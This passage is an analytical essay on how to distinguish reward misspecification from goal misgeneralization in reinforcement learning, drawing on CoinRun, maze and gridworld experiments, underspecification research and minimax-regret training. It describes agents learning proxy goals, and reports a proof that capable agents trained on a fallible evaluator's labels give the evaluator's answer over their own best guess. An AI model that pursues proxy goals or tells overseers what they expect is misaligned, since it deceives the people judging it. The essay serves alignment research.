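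Under Wentworth's standard, both designers get the same diagnosis, because in both cases a red-seeking policy is optimal in training and bad in deployment. The diagnosis is accurate, but neither designer can tell from it whether to edit the reward code or the maze generator. The commenter values the split for this reason, and also thinks Wentworth's standard is too demanding, because an objective whose optimal policies all generalize well is practically unobtainable.

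The commenter's other way of drawing the line works less well. Under this definition, training generally cannot produce an aligned model after an outer alignment failure, whereas after an inner one an aligned optimal model exists and the data push towards a different one. But as long as every exit is red, an agent that seeks exits also gets full reward under "reward red things", so training could produce that agent by luck even though the reward is wrong.

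The repair does not always match the diagnosis either. The commenter concedes that suitable new mazes may be harder to find than another correct reward that makes the right policy easier to learn. A designer would then fix an inner alignment failure by changing the reward, which the commenter finds "really counter intuitive".

### Rewards the agent never received

The maze also shows the main drawback of the reward-only definition. On the training mazes, the two reward functions give the same reward at every step. An algorithm such as PPO changes the network only in response to rewards that the agent receives, so two runs with the same random seed would produce identical networks. Both agents would walk past the same blue exit for the same reasons. Under the reward-scoring test, however, one failure counts as misspecification and the other as goal misgeneralization, because the two functions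 assign different rewards to blue exits, even though neither agent ever received those rewards.

This should trouble anyone who wants the label to identify what caused the behaviour, and it troubles Ngo. He notes that a policy's misbehaviour in a test environment, where it gets no further training, depends on the rewards it received in training and on how it generalizes from them. The misbehaviour cannot depend on how anyone evaluates the old reward function in the test environment. He therefore offers a second framing, based on causes.

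The objection has less force if the label is meant to guide repairs. The unused values of a reward function did not affect the agent that failed, but they will affect the next one if the designers train it on a wider range of mazes. They also affect some agents directly. The robot in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' lava example consults the reward function to plan its route through the new environment. If the function gives no penalty for lava, the robot goes through it because of that omission. The CoinRun network, by contrast, does not consult the reward function when it chooses its actions.

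A more serious difficulty is that the unused values may be accidental. The coin reward is easy to extend, because the code detects contact with a coin wherever the coin lies. In the opening story of the lava paper, however, Alice's reward depends on a perception system that she has trained to recognise grass and dirt. Its classification of lava is meaningless, so the resulting reward is arbitrary. Suppose a trained policy, which no longer consults the reward, drives into the lava. Whether this counts as misspecification or goal misgeneralization would depend on how the system happens to classify something it has never seen. If it labels lava as dirt, the reward is high and the failure counts as misspecification, but if it labels lava as something heavily penalised, the reward is low and the same failure counts as goal misgeneralization.

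Ngo's caveat covers such cases. He thinks it is reasonable to apply the original reward in the new environment if the two environments are similar, as when a Go program that has played against an AI meets a human. He thinks the same if the reward is very general, as when it comes from human judges. After a large change, there may be several reasonable ways to extend the reward, even when it comes from human judges, and the two failures become harder to tell apart. In his 2020 exchange with Wentworth, he had defined an outer alignment problem as behaviour that would score highly under the training reward "or a natural generalisation of it", but this definition doesn't specify who decides which generalisations are natural.

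Experts' judgements seem to be unstable for a related reason. *Pop quiz* (2023) reports an informal survey of more than ten full-time alignment researchers, who classified two descriptions of an AI failure. A majority called the first one outer misalignment, and almost all called the second one inner misalignment. The second description only added information to the first, so if the second was clearly inner misalignment, the first could not clearly have been outer misalignment. The group was small, and its answers concern the broader terms "outer" and "inner" rather than the reward-scoring test. Still, they suggest that alignment researchers fill in missing details without noticing.

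Judging a reward function only by the situations that occurred in training avoids guessing how it extends to others, but it can miss a flaw in the reward. One participant in the discussion of Wentworth's post prefers to define outer alignment this way, partly because it is easier to check, but points out this problem in the lava gridworld. Suppose Alice's reward gives +100 for driving onto lava, but her training environment has no lava. The robot never collects the bonus, and the reward produces perfectly good behaviour in training, so it counts as correct. A robot that later drives through lava whenever it can is also doing what the reward favours, so it has not acquired a goal of its own. If outer alignment means good behaviour in training and inner alignment means good behaviour as judged by the reward, both conditions are met even though the robot drives into lava.

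Wentworth's standard avoids that absurdity, because a policy that seeks lava performs well in lava-free training and badly in deployment, so the objective fails the standard. But a reward of −100 for lava also fails, since without lava the penalty and the bonus produce identical training runs. Alice needs to know which reward she has written before she adds lava to the training environment, because the penalty would then teach her robot to go around the lava and the bonus would teach it to drive in.

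## The view that reward and environment together left the goal undecided

Alice's robot could not have learned how to treat lava in a training environment that had none, whatever reward she had written. A third position on CoinRun is similar. It holds that the coin reward was right and no level was faulty, but that the reward and levels together did not settle whether the agent should seek the coin or the right-hand end.

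### Incorrect and underspecified feedback

*Goal Misgeneralization* distinguishes specification gaming from goal misgeneralization by the feedback the system receives. In specification gaming the feedback is incorrect, because the behaviour with the best score is undesirable, whereas in goal misgeneralization it is *underspecified*, because several goals fit the scores the system received on its training data. Feedback here is narrower than the reward function. The CoinRun reward function covers coins anywhere in a level, but in training the agent received rewards only for coins at the end. The paper can therefore call a specification correct and the feedback from it underspecified.

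An appendix to the paper gives an example without a neural network. An assistant learns to book flights from a traveller's past choices. It scores each flight by cost, number of stops and whether it flies at night, and fits weights on these features to predict what she chose. From the first list of flights, she chose a non-stop night flight for 7 units over a one-stop night flight for 4 and a one-stop daytime flight for 8. From the second, she chose a non-stop night flight for 8 over a one-stop night flight for 5 and a one-stop daytime flight for 7.

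Her true weights are −1 for cost, −5 for each stop and −3 for flying at night. But weights of +1, −5 and +2 predict both choices just as well, and they describe somebody who enjoys expensive night flights. An assistant that settles on the second set then books the flight she would like least. Her choices accurately reflected her taste, and neither list was flawed. But she never had to choose between two non-stop flights, so the assistant could learn little from the lists about her views on price or night flying.

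Langosco and colleagues compare CoinRun to a problem in inverse reinforcement learning, the study of how to infer a reward function from behaviour. Sometimes the observed behaviour is optimal under two reward functions that would favour different behaviour in other situations. Researchers in that field call this *experimental unidentifiability*. They distinguish it from a harmless kind of unidentifiability, in which the two reward functions always rank policies the same way, for instance because they differ only in scale.

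### Underspecification in other kinds of machine learning

The term "underspecified" comes from a broader literature. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many predictors that do equally well on fresh data from the training distribution. These predictors can still behave very differently outside that distribution.

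Their simplest case is a simulated epidemic. The model has two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average time D that a patient stays infectious. Early in the epidemic almost everyone is still susceptible, so infections grow at a rate of about β − 1/D, and the early data determine only that one number. With invented values, β = 0.5 and D = 5 days give a growth rate of 0.3 a day, and so do β = 0.4 and D = 10 days. Pairs that fit the early data identically can predict peaks that differ by orders of magnitude, and the pair the fitting procedure returns depends on where it started. The researchers generated the data from the same model they then fitted, so neither the model nor the data contained a mistake.

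D'Amour and colleagues contrast underspecification with *structural* failure, in which the intended predictor cannot achieve the best training score. One network learned to diagnose skin cancer partly from the ink doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink may have reflected information missing from the picture, in which case a predictor that did not use it would have scored worse. In CoinRun, a perfect coin-seeker gets the top training score, so the failure is one of underspecification.

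To detect underspecification, D'Amour and colleagues retrain a model with small changes, often only a new random seed, and see whether the resulting versions diverge under stress tests. They trained 15 versions of a network that predicts acute kidney injury from hospital records. Scores on the main measure ranged from 34.59 to 36.61, but varied much more when the researchers shifted the time of day in the records. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) uses the same kind of variation to correct comparisons between medical-imaging models.

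CoinRun does not show this symptom, since the agent ran right with every seed. This is not strong evidence against underspecification, because D'Amour and colleagues describe their method as conservative, and a strong inductive bias can lead training to the same one of two tied policies every time. So an undecided goal need not make the agent unpredictable.

### A formal definition

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turn the idea into a definition. They separate a training environment into a descriptive part, which covers everything that can happen in it, and a training objective U. Let 𝒮 be the set of training distributions and Ũ some other objective. The environment is *ambiguous* between U and Ũ if both have the same optimal policies throughout training:

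$$\arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\sigma}^{\pi}[U] \;=\; \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\sigma}^{\pi}[\tilde U] \qquad \text{for every } \sigma \in \mathcal{S}$$

Ambiguity is harmless if the same behavior always satisfies both objectives. So there is a second condition, *substantial divergence*, which holds if, on some distribution, every policy that is best for Ũ does very badly by U. In CoinRun, U is "reach the coin", Ũ is "reach the right-hand end", and the two diverge when the coin is moved away from that end.

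Their lemma concerns a training method that may output any agent that is optimal for U on the training distributions. If the environment is ambiguous between U and a substantially divergent Ũ, the method may output an agent that pursues Ũ on new distributions. To prove this, they consider an agent that is optimal for Ũ everywhere. Because of the ambiguity, this agent is also optimal for U in training, so the method may output it. Because of the divergence, it does very badly by U on some distribution, which must lie outside training.

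The proof needs only half of the definition, namely that whatever is best for Ũ in training is also best for U. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) builds its account on this weaker condition. It calls a level non-distinguishing if every optimal policy for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal, because training on such a level never penalises an agent for pursuing the proxy optimally.

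The word "may" limits what the lemma establishes. Friedl and colleagues count a training method as indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it could output either. The lemma therefore shows which outcomes developers cannot rule out, but not how likely those outcomes are. It doesn't include inductive bias, which made the CoinRun agent run right in particular.

Under this definition, ambiguity is a property of the objective and the training distribution taken together. If the designers keep the coin reward but scatter the coins, the optimal policies for reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end differ. If they keep the default levels but reward the agent for touching crates, whose positions already vary, the coin's fixed position no longer matters. To train an agent to pursue the coin rather than the right-hand end, though, they have to change the levels, because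 no reward can distinguish two policies that behave identically on the existing ones.

### How much a few moved coins would change

Wentworth's argument already implied that a few moved coins would end the tie but give the coin-seeker only a small lead. A worked example shows how little that lead can be worth. All the numbers in it are invented except the reward of 10 for a coin. Suppose that a share *a* of the training levels has a randomly placed coin, and that an agent running right hits such a coin by accident 40 per cent of the time. Ignore discounting and assume that neither agent ever dies. The coin-seeker then averages 10, and the right-runner averages

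$$10\,(1-a) + 0.4 \times 10\,a \;=\; 10 - 6a$$

| Share of levels with a moved coin (invented) | Coin-seeker | Right-runner | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 10 | 9.88 | 0.12 |
| 0.10 | 10 | 9.40 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 10 | 4 | 6 |

At any share above zero, the training environment is no longer formally ambiguous, but at 0.02 the coin-seeker outscores the right-runner by just over one per cent. A coin-seeker that died in 1.2 per cent of levels would do no better than a right-runner that never died, so learning to jump one awkward obstacle could raise the score as much as learning the right goal.

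Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this point. Rewards are scaled so that the best possible total is 1, and training is assumed to stop at some policy within ε of the best average. If the share of distinguishing levels is no larger than ε, that policy can be one that pursues the proxy goal and fails in deployment. In the invented example, the scaled gap is 0.6*a*, so with ε set to 0.02, running right remains acceptable until about 3.3 per cent of the levels have moved coins. Real thresholds vary from game to game. In experiments, the share of distinguishing levels that prevents the failure has ranged from about one to ten per cent.

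*Goal Misgeneralization* describes such a near-tie. An agent in a small grid earns points for apples, loses them when monsters catch it, and can pick up shields for protection. Its training episodes lasted only 25 steps, and monsters were present for almost all of them, so going for shields was nearly always sensible. The agent ate some apples and was never rewarded for a shield, so the training data contained enough to distinguish the intended goal from collecting shields. Yet in longer test episodes, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone. Requiring an exact tie would therefore miss cases that should worry designers.

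### What settles the goal instead

When the reward and levels leave the goal undecided, something else determines what the agent does. D'Amour and colleagues describe the choice among equally good predictors as arbitrary, but more recent evidence suggests it can be orderly.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find an object of a particular shape and colour in a maze. They then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects in mazes, with 100 episodes per pair. Training had not rewarded a preference between two objects. Yet a single score per object, assigned separately for each agent, correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in about 90 per cent of held-out pairs. Shape usually mattered more than colour.

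Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite. They trained their agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem, which matched the original goal in colour but not in shape, 89 per cent of the time. Both teams trained with PPO, and their different results suggest that the outcome depends on details of the objects, images and networks rather than on a general rule about shape and colour.

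An agent's goal can also depend on the order of its training. Brown and Young trained most of their agents on one object first and then on another. The agents kept preferences from the first stage through the second, and when the two objects shared a feature, reversing the order could change the final preferences considerably. The experiments used small mazes and simple objects, but they show that two agents can finish training on the same reward and the same levels with different goals.

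### Whether an undecided specification is a bad one

A supporter of the broader definition can accept all of this and reply that a specification is bad if it leaves the goal undecided, as Wentworth's standard implies.

The reply goes too far if it means that every undecided question is a fault. D'Amour and colleagues think that some aspect of any complex modern model will almost certainly be underspecified, and that the challenge is to keep this from affecting what the application requires. The coin's fixed position did not harm CoinRun's original benchmark, for instance, and became a problem only when other researchers wanted an agent that could find a moved coin.

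Defenders of the reward-only definition can object that the goal was never undecided, since anyone who reads the reward code knows what the designers chose. "Undecided" accurately describes what training conveyed but is misleading about what the designers wanted. The maze with the yellow line is a purer case of an undecided goal, because Langosco and colleagues call the agent's choice of the gem a misgeneralization only if the designers meant the agent to collect lines.

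Supporters of all three positions can agree on the facts about CoinRun, namely that the two policies earned equal reward in training, that inductive bias determined which one the agent learned, and that moving some coins would have favoured the coin-seeker. They disagree about whether to call the equal reward a fault in the specification, and the post *on the confusion between inner and outer misalignment* is right that people can settle that by agreeing on a division of responsibilities.

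But if "misspecified" covers every such case, the word no longer separates incorrect feedback from underspecified feedback, which is a factual difference. In the boat race, one of the top-scoring policies makes no progress even on the training track. In the skin-cancer case, the intended predictor cannot reach the top score. In CoinRun, the intended policy reaches the top score, and every other policy that reaches it also collects the coin in every training level. Checking this requires only the training levels, not a judgement about how the reward extends to situations that never arose. So if every exit in the training mazes is red, a designer who rewards "red things" and one who rewards "exits" get the same diagnosis, although only one of their rewards will still be right when a blue exit appears.

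The difference also affects whether a repair lowers training performance. When underspecification is the main problem, D'Amour and colleagues expect that designers can add constraints without such a loss. In a preliminary test, they retrained the kidney model without time stamps, and it scored as well as before. A coin-seeking agent likewise loses no reward on the default levels. Removing the ink from the skin pictures, however, would probably lower the training score, because the ink carried real information about the diagnosis.

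Adding the missing situations to training does not always fix the problem. In one of Friedl and colleagues' examples, an agent learns to judge whether code is correct, using labels from a human engineer. Every label in training is accurate, so giving the correct answer and giving the engineer's answer earn the same reward. The two answers differ only on code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to notice. If the developers added such code to the training set, the engineer would mark it as correct, and an agent that pointed out the flaw would lose reward. Friedl and colleagues prove, under some technical assumptions, that once an evaluator makes mistakes that the agent can learn to predict, every fully capable agent gives the evaluator's answer instead of its own best guess. Adding the code would therefore change the feedback from underspecified to incorrect. Under the broader definition,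 the task is misspecified with or without the added code, although without it an honest agent could still earn full reward.

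## What changes when experimenters alter the levels, the reward or the learner

In CoinRun, designers can safely add situations missing from training, because the coin reward is correct wherever the coin is. Several teams have tested how varied the training levels need to be, in CoinRun and in similar games. Others kept the training levels the same and changed the reward or the learner.

### Moving coins and cheese

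In 2022, Langosco and colleagues trained a series of CoinRun agents that differed only in what share of their training levels had a randomly placed coin. They counted how often each agent died or got stuck in ordinary levels, and how often it missed the coin and went to the end in levels with randomly placed coins. They kept the two counts separate because an agent that dies early also misses the coin. When just 2 per cent of the training levels had randomly placed coins, agents went to the end without the coin far less often, and larger shares reduced this failure further.

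The DeepMind replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* varied how far the coin could be from the right-hand edge of the level, instead of how many levels had a moved coin. The researchers drew the coin's horizontal position from a range ending at that edge and widened the range from one run to the next. They also used a different training algorithm, V-MPO, and a network with memory. Agents trained only with coins in the rightmost 20 per cent of the level went on to collect coins anywhere in it.

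Both teams used an invisible coin to measure how often an agent would hit the coin by accident. The DeepMind agent trained only on default levels earned almost the same reward whether or not it could see the coin, so its successes were probably accidental.

Moving the target a short distance helped much less in a maze. Langosco and colleagues adapted Maze, a Procgen game in which a mouse looks for cheese. When the cheese was always in the top right corner during training, the mouse learned to go to that corner and ignored cheese elsewhere. They then trained with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner, and enlarged the region from size 1 to size 16. Larger regions helped the mouse do better when the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, but it still relied on location until the region was quite large.

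Langosco and colleagues found this somewhat surprising, because the corner was no longer a perfect guide to the cheese. These mazes often distinguished the two goals, but the mouse probably kept going to the corner because doing so reduced its reward only slightly. With a discount of 0.999, a mouse that goes to the corner first and then walks ten steps to the cheese loses about one per cent of its reward. In CoinRun, by contrast, an agent that runs past the coin usually loses the whole reward.

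### Keys, monsters and trees

Langosco and colleagues used their Keys and Chests game to show a failure, not to test a remedy. They suggest that the agent learned to hoard keys because it encountered keys more often than rewards during training, which made collecting keys easier to learn than opening chests.

*Goal Misgeneralization* varied only the episode length in Monster Gridworld, a game with apples, monsters and shields, and kept the reward and starting map the same. Each episode began with five of each object. When a monster hit an agent that held a shield, the monster and the shield both disappeared. The researchers trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps, with ten random seeds for each length, and tested them on episodes of 200 steps.

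The agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200-step episodes, while those trained on 25-step episodes collected more shields and fewer apples. Only the longer episodes included much time after the agent had destroyed all the monsters. During that time, agents trained on the longer episodes picked up shields about as often as an agent moving at random.

The situations an agent meets also depend on how long and how well it plays, so comparing the reward code or the maps could not have revealed the difference between these runs.

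Another game from *Goal Misgeneralization*, Tree Gridworld, has no separate test phase. The agent earns a point for each tree it chops and keeps learning in a world that never resets. Trees grow back faster when more of them are standing. While the agent was clumsy, chopping faster always earned it more points. Once it became skilled, it cut down nearly every tree and earned almost no points for a long time before it learned to leave enough standing.

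The recovery was possible because a new tree could still appear on an empty grid, with a probability of one in a million. When the researchers set that probability to zero, the agent wiped out the trees permanently. The reward was the same in both versions, but only the first gave the agent a chance to learn from its mistake.

### Searching for distinguishing levels with minimax regret

In the coin and cheese experiments, somebody had to know in advance what to vary. In 2025, Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested training methods that look for useful levels themselves. These methods choose levels by *regret*, the gap between the best return that any policy could get in a level and the return that the current policy gets:

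$$G(\pi;\ell) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\ell) - V(\pi;\ell)$$

Here ℓ is a level and V is the expected discounted reward. An agent that runs right as well as possible has zero regret in a default CoinRun level, but a regret of nearly 10 in a level where it jumps over an easily reached coin.

Ordinary training maximizes average return over a fixed distribution of levels. *Minimax regret* training pits the agent against a second program, the adversary, which chooses the distribution of levels Λ that gives the agent the most regret:

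$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{\Lambda}\ \mathbb{E}_{\ell \sim \Lambda}\big[G(\pi;\ell)\big]$$

In the invented CoinRun example with 2 per cent of coins moved, running right lowered an agent's average score by only 0.12 points out of 10. An adversary would choose only levels from that 2 per cent in which the agent misses the coin and scores zero.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an ideal version of this training prevents goal misgeneralization however rare the distinguishing levels are. If the agent can see the whole level, some policy plays every level perfectly, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. If training finds a policy within ε of that minimum, its regret is at most ε on any distribution the adversary could choose. These include the deployment distribution, so its return there is within ε of the best possible. If the agent sees only part of a level, some regret may be unavoidable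 and the guarantee is weaker.

The proof assumes an adversary that always finds the worst levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two existing methods that approximate one.

- *Robust prioritized level replay* keeps a store of 4,096 levels. In some rounds, it draws new levels from the ordinary generator and estimates the agent's regret in them, without training on them. In other rounds, the agent trains on levels from the store. The method keeps the levels with the highest estimated regret, so a level that the agent gets wrong can come back repeatedly until the agent improves.
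- *ACCEL* does the same, but also makes small random edits to the levels it has just used for training. It can therefore turn one difficult level into many similar ones.

The repetition matters because an agent meets very few rare levels in ordinary training. With the paper's settings, a run of 200 million steps draws about 1.6 million levels. If one level in 100,000 is distinguishing, the agent meets only about 16 of them.

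Both methods need an estimate of the best possible return in each level. One estimate is the highest return the agent has achieved there. The researchers also computed the exact value with a path-finding algorithm, to simulate a better estimator than designers usually have.

They compared the methods in three games on a 13-by-13 grid. In Cheese in the Corner, the cheese is in the top left corner in ordinary levels and can be anywhere in distinguishing ones. In Cheese on a Dish, the cheese lies on a dish in ordinary levels and apart from it in distinguishing ones. Reaching either object ends the episode, but only the cheese earns a reward. Their version of Keys and Chests has 3 keys and 10 chests in ordinary levels, and 10 keys and 3 chests in distinguishing ones. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001 to 10 per cent, with 0 and 100 per cent for comparison, and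 tested the agents on distinguishing levels.

| Game | Ordinary training | Regret-based training |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Pursues the wrong goal until the share reaches about 10% | Every version succeeds at 1%, and some at lower shares |
| Cheese on a Dish | Succeeds from about 1% | Succeeds at some shares where ordinary training fails |
| Keys and Chests | Pursues the wrong goal until the share reaches about 10% | Result depends on how well the method estimates regret |

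The agents that failed on distinguishing levels were still competent. They did well on ordinary levels, and on distinguishing levels they skilfully reached the empty corner or the empty dish.

ACCEL with exact regret gave the best results and performed well in all three games at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels, down to one in 100,000. With estimated regret, it did worse than ordinary training in Keys and Chests. That game's distinguishing levels have few chests, so an agent seldom gets a high return by luck. The best return so far is therefore a poor estimate of the best possible return, and ACCEL repeats the wrong levels.

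Longer ordinary training only partly substituted for regret-based methods. In Cheese on a Dish, with one distinguishing level in 1,000, agents gradually stopped pursuing the dish after 200 million steps. When distinguishing levels were rarer, even 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training did not match what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

Regret-based training also had limits. When the rare distinguishing levels had cheese only in a small region around the corner, regret-based training prevented the failure only in some cases, while ordinary training did badly at every region size. The researchers also took one trained agent from each setting and tested it in a single maze with the cheese in each of 122 positions. Some agents had blind spots, positions where they still failed to get the cheese.

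When the generator produced no distinguishing levels, the methods had none to repeat. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits could add a wall or move the mouse, but they could not move the cheese off the corner. In a further test, the researchers allowed edits that move the cheese, and ACCEL then prevented the failure even when the generator produced no distinguishing levels, but only because someone had written such an edit.

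An adversary that selected mazes for low return instead of high regret would favour unsolvable ones. If walls cut the mouse off from the cheese, every policy earns nothing, so the maze has the lowest possible return even though no agent could learn from it. Its regret is zero, because no policy could do better. When the researchers tried a low-return adversary in Cheese in the Corner, in most settings about 80 per cent of its stored mazes were unsolvable, compared with about 18 per cent of ordinary mazes. The agents did badly even on ordinary levels.

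Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that once designers find levels that distinguish the intended goal from a proxy, they can train the agent on them, and that the reward function reliably favours the intended goal in those levels. They acknowledge that reward functions may be wrong in exactly these unusual cases.

The maze with red exits shows why the second assumption matters. If the designer rewards "red things", an agent that correctly heads for a blue exit has high regret when there is a red object in a corner. The adversary would keep picking that maze until the agent went for the red object.

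### Changing the reward on the same levels

If the designers of the default CoinRun levels raised the reward for a coin in the middle of a level from 10 to 1,000 and changed nothing else, training would produce the same agent. PPO learns only from rewards that the agent receives, and no training level has a coin there.

Changing the reward for situations that occur in training can make a difference, although it cannot break the tie between the two goals on the default levels. If a few training levels have moved coins, designers can make those levels count for more by raising their reward. In the invented example, where 2 per cent of coins have moved, the coin-seeker leads by just over one per cent. If a moved coin were worth 100 instead of 10, the coin-seeker would average 11.8 and the right-runner 10.6, a lead of about ten per cent.

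Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, changed the reward while keeping the training mazes the same. They used the maze with cheese near the top right corner and varied the size of the region where it could appear. They trained an agent with the usual cheese reward for 50 million steps, then showed some of its paths to the language model GPT-4 Turbo and asked how the training might fail to generalize. In 80 per cent of queries, the response included the problem that the agent could not tell the cheese from its location.

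Next, the researchers ran the agent without further training in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, and recorded 158 paths. GPT-4 Turbo picked the preferred path from each of about 1,800 pairs. The researchers used these choices to train a *reward model*, a network that assigns rewards so that preferred paths tend to get higher totals. They then trained the agent for another 25 million steps in the original mazes, with the reward model replacing the cheese reward.

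When the cheese was always in the corner during training (region size 1), the new reward did not improve the agent's performance in mazes with cheese elsewhere. For region sizes 2 to 7 and 9, the agent did better than one trained with the cheese reward throughout, and the gain was largest at size 4. Nait El Barj and Sautory explain that the reward model penalized an agent for going to the corner when the cheese was somewhere else. That situation never arose in training at size 1, so the penalty could not apply.

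The experiment does not fully isolate the effect of the reward. The agent trained only in the original mazes, but the reward model trained on paths through mazes where the cheese could be anywhere. The reward therefore gave the agent information about mazes it never trained in. The judge, GPT-4 Turbo, was also unreliable. In a separate check, it correctly judged whether a path reached the cheese 77 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

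### Changing the learner

In Langosco and colleagues' yellow-gem test, the agent chose the gem over a red line in 89 per cent of 102 episodes, which exclude mazes where it had to cross the line to reach the gem. This preference suggests an inductive bias towards colour, but the experimenters did not change the learner to test this.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that the agent often could not see the line in this test. The game shrinks its picture from 512 to 64 pixels on each side before the agent sees it. In a sample of 100 levels, this made the line disappear about half the time and the gem about a fifth. The agent often chose the gem when it could not see the line, so the 89 per cent figure is weak evidence that it preferred colour.

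The researchers built a simpler version with small mazes, pure colours and objects that were always large enough to see. They then trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, which set each network's starting parameters and training mazes. Most agents still strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but many chose the line when it was green.

The explanation seems to lie in how computers store colour. The network receives an image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can find a yellow line in either the red or the green grid. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that agents relying on the green grid pursued the green line and those relying on the red grid pursued the gem, so the apparent choice between colour and shape depended partly on which grid an agent used.

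They tested this by training another 100 agents in mazes with black backgrounds. An agent's choice between a green line and a red line accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in its choice between a yellow gem and a red line. This supports their explanation but leaves much of the variation unexplained. They also trained agents to reach a red line, which shows up only in the red grid when the background is black, and expected no misgeneralization. But when offered a choice between a yellow line and a red gem, the agents split about evenly.

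The random seed could change what an agent pursued, even with the same reward, maze generator and algorithm. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly competent.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues deliberately varied the learner's input in Cheese on a Dish, where the agent sees a stack of grids, each marking where one kind of object is. One grid showed the cheese, and the researchers changed how many identical grids showed the dish. With one dish grid, ordinary training was fairly resistant to the failure even when distinguishing levels were rare, but agents became much more likely to pursue the dish as grids were added. The main experiments used six dish grids, so the one per cent threshold for this game depends partly on that choice.

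In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tried to solve the original problem with a new algorithm, ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation). Armstrong and one co-author worked for Aligned AI Limited, the company that developed ACE, and so had a commercial interest in the result. ACE is proprietary and the paper only outlines it, so other researchers could not repeat the experiment from the paper alone.

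The ACE agent first trained on default levels in the usual way. It then explored 50 levels with moved coins, where it received no rewards, and saved the images from its first 50 steps. ACE compared these images with those that had earned a reward in training and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for reaching the coin. A human could then compare a typical image for each candidate and choose the coin. The agent then trained for another 100,000 steps on levels with moved coins, using the chosen candidate as its reward. A "prudent" version skipped the human choice and maximized the average of the two candidates.

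| Agent | Levels in which it reached the moved coin |
|---|---|
| Random mix of rightward moves and jumps | 55.50% |
| Ordinary training | 59.13% |
| Prudent ACE | 65.42% |
| ACE with the human choice | 71.70% |

Each trained agent played 50,000 test levels. The ordinary agent did slightly better than random rightward moves, but this may only be because it was good at avoiding monsters and lava. The ACE agent seemed to pursue the coin. In one level, both agents jumped over the coin, and the ACE agent went back for it while the ordinary agent kept jumping against the end wall.

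Armstrong and colleagues say that ACE solves the CoinRun problem, but it still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels. They did not compare it with an agent trained with the real reward on levels where the coin had been moved, so it is unclear how many of those misses a better method could have avoided.

ACE also changed more than the learner. It used images from levels with moved coins and continued training on those levels. A human choice established that the designers wanted the coin, which the training rewards had left open. The prudent version pursued both goals without that human choice, and it reached fewer coins.

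## Does the broader definition make misspecification unfalsifiable?

In the coin and cheese experiments, agents learned the wrong goal when levels that distinguish it from the intended goal were missing from training or too rare. Under the broader definition, designers who leave out such levels have specified the task badly. In the comments on Wentworth's 2020 post, *"Inner Alignment Failures" Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures*, Richard Ngo objected that training environments can never be identical to deployment and that nobody can simulate every dangerous behaviour in advance. He concluded that Wentworth's definition "in practice will make every problem an outer misalignment problem".

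Few people would dispute that training and test distributions differ in practice. In an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture, the speaker tells students that the two are never equal in the real world. Even collections of billions of images don't fully match it, partly because the world changes after they are collected.

Wentworth and Ngo were arguing about "outer alignment", but the objection applies equally to the broader definition of a specification. It contains three complaints, which need different answers:

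- The claim that every deployment failure is misspecification is circular. It follows from the definition, so no observation could refute it.
- The standard is impossible to meet. If every policy that is optimal in training must behave well in deployment, one unforeseen situation is enough to fail it.
- The word becomes vague. If it applies to every failure, it no longer tells an engineer what went wrong.

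### Whether any objective could meet the standard

Taken literally, Wentworth's standard is impossible to meet. Suppose deployment includes a level that never appears in training, and the agent can tell that it is different. A policy that is optimal in training and behaves well everywhere can be altered to behave as badly as possible in the new level and the same as before everywhere else. The altered policy gets the same training score, so it is also optimal, and the objective fails the standard. This is true for any reward function, because the training score doesn't include rewards from the new level.

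A commenter on Wentworth's post gives an extreme version, in which designers attach a 0 to every training input and a 1 to every deployment input. Nothing else differs between the two, but no deployment input ever appeared in training, so a policy that is optimal in training could do anything on inputs marked 1. By Wentworth's standard, adding the digit makes a good objective bad.

An objective can fail even without new inputs. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, describes a program that learns to tell dogs from cats and is then tested on the same pictures with all the labels swapped. If the program was always right in training, it would now always be wrong. The chapter concludes that learning a robust classifier is impossible without some assumption about how the training and test distributions are related.

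Wentworth replied that he was asking for less than this. Training and deployment may differ, as long as the system is robust to "whatever kinds of distribution shifts we care about". He thought this was achievable and cited causal structure learning, methods that try to work out which variables cause which. Causal relations often stay the same when other patterns in the data change.

His reply works if designers say which shifts they care about. For example, Abdel Sadek and colleagues study minimax regret training, whose ideal version guarantees near-optimal reward on any mixture of levels from a stated set. They also prove a converse, that any policy robust to every shift within the set must be a minimax regret policy. Both results apply only to levels in the set.

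Learning the causal structure of an environment offers less reassurance about an agent's goal. Friedl and colleagues cite a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt that an agent able to act optimally under every shift must have learned this structure. But the theorem takes the agent's goal as given. An agent could understand exactly how coins, walls and enemies work and still want to reach the right-hand end of the level.

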